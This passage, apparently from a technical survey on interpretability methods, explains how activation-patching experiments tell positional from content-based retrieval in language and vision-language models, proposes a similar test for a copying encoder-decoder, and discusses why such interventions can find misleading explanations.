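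The states also store a record of the previous token, which context matching needs. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) split a decoder-only Transformer into one tower that stores context and another that predicts the next token. Probes detected the record through the storage tower's final layer, and heads in the prediction tower matched against it. Disabling the heads that wrote the record hurt retrieval from the context more than it hurt other predictions. A state can hold both this record and a position tag, so finding one does not rule out that the decoder relies on the other.

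## Swapping internal states so that each strategy predicts a different answer

A position tag and a record of the neighbouring tokens normally lead the model to the same place in the source. To find out which one the model relies on, a researcher can move an internal state from one run into a run on another input, where the two lead to different places.

This is the interchange intervention from section 1, which many researchers call activation patching. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines it as fixing a variable to the value it would have on a different input. Its advantage over setting a state to zero is that the model produces the inserted state on some input.

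If the swap changes the output, the state matters. To learn which addressing strategy the model uses, the researcher has to choose the two inputs so that each candidate strategy predicts a different output after the swap. These predictions should also differ from the output without the swap. Otherwise, a swap with no effect could look like evidence for one of the strategies.

### Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim

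Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this design to study how decoder-only language models retrieve one member of a pair when given the other. Each prompt contains a list of pairs followed by a question about one of them, so the list serves as the source.

| Clause | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
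| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The correct answers are tea and pie. The researchers ran the model on the second prompt and saved the vector at the last token, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but has not yet retrieved it. They then inserted this vector into a run on the first prompt. They considered three mechanisms:

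- The positional mechanism stores the number of the clause that holds the answer. In the second prompt this is clause two, so after the swap the model should answer "jam".
- The lexical mechanism stores the name in the question, which is Ann. In the first prompt Ann loves ale, so the model should answer "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word, "pie". That word also occurs in the first prompt, so the model should find it there and answer "pie".

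If the swap has no effect, the answer is still "tea". Without a swap, all three mechanisms lead to "tea", so a correct answer can't distinguish them.

The positional mechanism uses absolute position, but counts clauses instead of tokens. The other two mechanisms are content-based. A decoder-only model needs something like the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?". When the model processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so the state for "Tim" cannot record what he loves, and a search for a state that mentions tea would not find that state. However, the state for "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it reads the question.

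### Short lists and long lists

According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the prevailing view was that language models retrieve paired items by position. The model would use the question to identify the relevant clause, then retrieve the answer by that clause's number. The clearest support came from Feng and Steinhardt (2024) and Prakash and colleagues (2025), who used lists of only two or three groups and asked only about the last item in a group. Two other 2024 studies, by Prakash and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, found signs of a positional mechanism in lists of seven groups, but it predicted the models' behaviour less well.

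A list of two groups has no middle, and a list of three has only one group in the middle. Lists this short will therefore hardly show whether a model tracks position well at the ends but poorly in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 groups. In their main experiments, each group had three items, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, position determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers.

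This figure somewhat understates the role of position. In many of the other cases, the model gave an item that none of the three mechanisms predicted. These items mostly came from groups near the one that position predicted, and became rarer with distance from it. The model therefore still used position in the middle of the list, but imprecisely. Probes of the stored states also showed this pattern, as they easily distinguished the first and last groups from the rest, while the states for the middle groups overlapped.

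The researchers also varied the number of groups from 3 to 20. The more groups there were, the less often position determined the answer for groups in the middle of the list. Adding groups also lengthens the text, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length of the 20-group list. The results hardly changed, so the decline comes mainly from the number of groups rather than the length of the text.

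In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for much of the imprecision. When the question asked for the last item in a group, the model mostly used the lexical mechanism. When it asked for the first item, the model mostly used the reflexive mechanism, as expected from the order in which it reads the words, and when it asked for the middle item, the model used both.

Nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern. In the Qwen family, position had more influence in the larger models. The researchers tested two models on all ten tasks and the other seven on only two, so the evidence for the larger models is narrower. All the tasks use short facts in a fixed form, but the results also held when each group's phrasing was chosen at random.

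### A pointer or the answer itself

The design has one weakness. In the example, "pie" is both the word the reflexive pointer refers to and the correct answer to the second prompt. If the model answers "pie" after the swap, the inserted vector may simply have contained the finished answer.

To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer did not occur in the first. Ann now loves cod, for example. A vector that contained the answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the first prompt. When the researchers inserted the vector from the same layer as before, the model did not output "cod" but answered by position, with the usual imprecision in the middle of the list.

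The model might also have failed to output "cod" because it suppresses any word that is not in the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the swap one layer later, when the model had already retrieved the answer. This time it output the absent word, so the earlier vector contained a pointer. The choice of layer therefore determines whether a swap tests how the model finds the answer or only transfers the answer.

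In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens. For questions that rely on the reflexive mechanism, they stopped the key word in the question from attending to the same word in the list and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that rely on the lexical mechanism, they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed items, and accuracy was still 90%. This fits the proposed mechanisms, because the lexical one needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive one must first retrieve a pointer from the list.

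### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for how the three mechanisms combine. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point after a swap. The score for the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

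The first term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, so position also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. The curve and the weights $w$ are learned from the model's behaviour.

Each of the three mechanisms can point to any of the 20 groups, which gives 8,000 combinations. The researchers made 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing. They measured success by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The table gives the results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the musician task.

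| Version of the formula | Question asks for first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Imprecise position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
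| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages a similarity of 0.95. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this with 0.44 for the prevailing view, which they represent as exact position only, and 0.5 for a uniform guess. Position alone does worse than guessing because the measure severely penalises misplaced certainty. If a formula is certain of one group and the language model gives that group a probability of 20%, the similarity is about 0.39, even if the model gives most of the remaining probability to the groups next to it.

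The lower rows therefore show that position matters but is imprecise. A formula with only the bell curve scores between 0.69 and 0.84, and removing the curve from the full formula lowers the score to about 0.67 for every type of question. The prevailing view was right that position matters, but wrong to treat it as exact and sufficient. The scores compare averages over 150 swaps, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts individual answers that well.

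To test the three mechanisms in longer and more natural text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The pattern changed little until the text was about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model's answers matched the position, or fell near it, slightly more often. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable position information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

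### Position identifiers in images

Position seems to play a similar role in a model that reads images. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its source memory consists of the states for the image patches. Given an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, the model had to describe the last one. In the middle layers, the vector at the end of the caption mostly reflected where that object was. In later layers, it mostly reflected the object's colour and shape.

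To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers used pairs of images. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption so far mentions only the red square. The model should describe the blue circle next. The second image swaps the two objects, so the blue circle is on the left. The researchers took a head's output at the end of the caption from the run on the second image and inserted it into the run on the first. If the head represents the position of the object to be described, its output now indicates the left, and the model should say "red". If it represents the object's colour, nothing should change, because the answer is "blue" in both runs. The heads that changed the answer to "red" were mostly in layers 18 to 21.

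In a second pair of images, the positions stayed the same but another object replaced the blue circle. The heads that carried over the new object's colour were mostly in layers 21 to 27, just after the position heads. The two results suggest that the model first finds the object's position and then uses it to retrieve the object's features.

Assouel and colleagues also changed the position information in the image itself. In a grid of four objects, they took the attention keys at place A and place B, and averaged the difference between them over many images. The features of individual objects should cancel out in this average and leave a vector $D$ for the difference in position. They then changed the keys to

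$$K_A' = K_A + D, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D$$

If a key is the sum of a part for the object and a part for its position, this change to the keys gives each object the other's position without changing its features. The researchers asked the model for the colour of one of the shapes. When they changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other shape's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The change had much less effect in earlier layers.

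This is strong evidence that the model uses position identifiers to retrieve the colour. The overall strategy is a hybrid of content and position, because the model must first use the shape named in the question to find the position. The test used only four objects, each in a corner of the grid, so the success rate may not hold for the middle of a crowded image. The early tests on language models had much the same limitation.

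### The same test for an encoder-decoder copier

The same design could test an encoder-decoder model that copies its source. This is a proposal, not a published experiment, and it assumes a recurrent decoder like CopyNet's that has learned to copy strings of random letters from beginning to end.

Source A is "k m n r s t" and source B is "s k t m r n". The researcher lets the model copy the first two letters of B, "s k", and saves the decoder's state. They then let the model copy the first four letters of A, replace the decoder's state with the saved one, and see which letter the model writes next. The encoder states for A stay in place, so the decoder reads A with a state it formed while copying B.

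| What determines the next letter | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Absolute position: two letters copied, so go to the third place | n |
| Step: the last read was at the second place, so move one place on | n |
| Matching the last letter, k | m |
| An answer carried over from B | t |
| The run on A, if the swap has no effect | s |

The swap comes after four letters of A because, after two, the run on A would write n even without intervention. A swap with no effect would then look like evidence for position.

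The researcher must also control the decoder's other inputs. At each step the decoder normally receives the letter it has just written, but after the swap it must receive k, the last letter from the run on B. If it received r, the last letter it had copied from A, a model that matches letters would write s, and the swap would seem to have failed. If the swap came after only two letters of A, the last letter would be m, and the same model would write n, the answer that position predicts.

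In CopyNet, the selective read has to come from the run on B as well. If the model recomputed it on A, it would find the letter k at the first position and return the state stored there. A decoder that moves one position on from its last read would then write m, the same answer as a decoder that matches letters.

The attentive read for the next step, by contrast, has to come from A. If the researcher saves the decoder's state after it has done this read on B, the state may already contain the answer t. The two layers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared differed in the same way, and their control would also work here. If the copier writes t, the researcher can replace the t in B with v, which does not occur in A. A model that had carried the answer over would then write v, as long as v is in its vocabulary.

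With a Transformer decoder, the researcher would have to replace more than one vector. Each layer can also read the vectors of the letters already written, so those from the run on A could still influence the next letter.

A single pair of sources would not be enough. In A, the letter m is right next to n, so a decoder that tracks position imprecisely might write m without matching anything. Longer strings would help if the positions that the strategies predict vary independently, as they did in the lists of 20 groups. Some pairs should also have sources of different lengths, because otherwise an answer of n does not show whether the decoder counts from the beginning or the end of the source. Testing whether a model matches longer contexts would need sources that share longer fragments. The fragment "s k" does not occur in A, so a model that matches two letters has only a partial match to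 follow.

The test also fails to separate the two position rules, which both predict n. In CopyNet, the researcher could separate them by replacing only the selective read. Suppose the model has copied "k m" from A, and the researcher inserts the selective read that followed the first letter of B, which is the state for s at position 1. A decoder that adds one to the position of its last read should go to position 2 and write m. A decoder that matches the inserted letter should write t, which follows s in A. A decoder that counts its own output, or matches the letter it has just received, should still write n. This would be a fairly direct test of Gu and colleagues' "location+1" account of CopyNet.

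### When several explanations pass the same test

An intervention can rule out strategies that predict the wrong output, but more than one explanation may still fit. In the tiny network from section 2, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to locate one or the other of their two algorithms with a perfect score. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

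This matters if the question is which strategy a model uses, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any explanation that passes will do. They acknowledge that their networks are very unlike large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

Interventions on part of a state have a related problem. A strategy's variables rarely correspond to single units, so researchers often learn a transformation that rearranges the state into separate parts, swap one part, and transform the result back. Csordás and colleagues did this with the recurrent copiers in section 7. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation is unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits almost any network perfectly.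 The proof mainly requires that the network solves the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and never gives two inputs the same internal state. A sufficiently flexible transformation can in effect decode the exact input from the state and make each swap produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. The algorithm being tested stores whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible transformation, swapping this variable always gave the predicted name, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

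The theorem does not directly undermine the experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues or the main test proposed for the copier. Both replace a whole vector with one from another run, so no learned transformation could produce the result by itself. But the problem would fully apply if the copier wrote n and a researcher then wanted to find the part of the decoder's state that stores the position.

Flexible transformations can make a test detect a position code that isn't there, so one response is to allow only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. But the restriction can also make the test miss a real position code. The small copiers in section 7 marked a token's position by how strongly they represented it, and a linear search failed to find this code.

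Another reply is to test the transformation on new inputs. The one Sutter and colleagues trained failed on names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues base their response on this kind of generalisation. They accept that the unusual transformations in the theorem give control over the network, and they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that this is a poor explanation unless it also predicts the network's behaviour in untested cases. For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned a general method, it should also work for arrows. A transformation that has little to do with how the network normally works is unlikely to support such predictions.

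Linear transformations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one can combine a direction that separates the inputs but has no role in the task with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Swapping states along the combined direction makes the first direction appear to control the output. The paper uses this method to make the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the following verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. In the same way, a transformation could link an unused trace of position to a direction that changes where the decoder reads, and so appear to find a position code.

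Their second example was harder to recognise as false. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear transformation seemed to find the variable that carries the one in two-digit addition. When the researchers removed the two dimensions it used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them. Makelov and colleagues had described a narrower version of the problem in 2024, in which the first direction has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not necessarily make an intervention misleading.

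A researcher looking for a position code in the copier could learn the transformation on some letters and lengths and test it on others. They could then remove the part of the state it identifies and see whether the model copies worse. They should also repeat the search on a copier with random weights, since a position code found there must come from the transformation.
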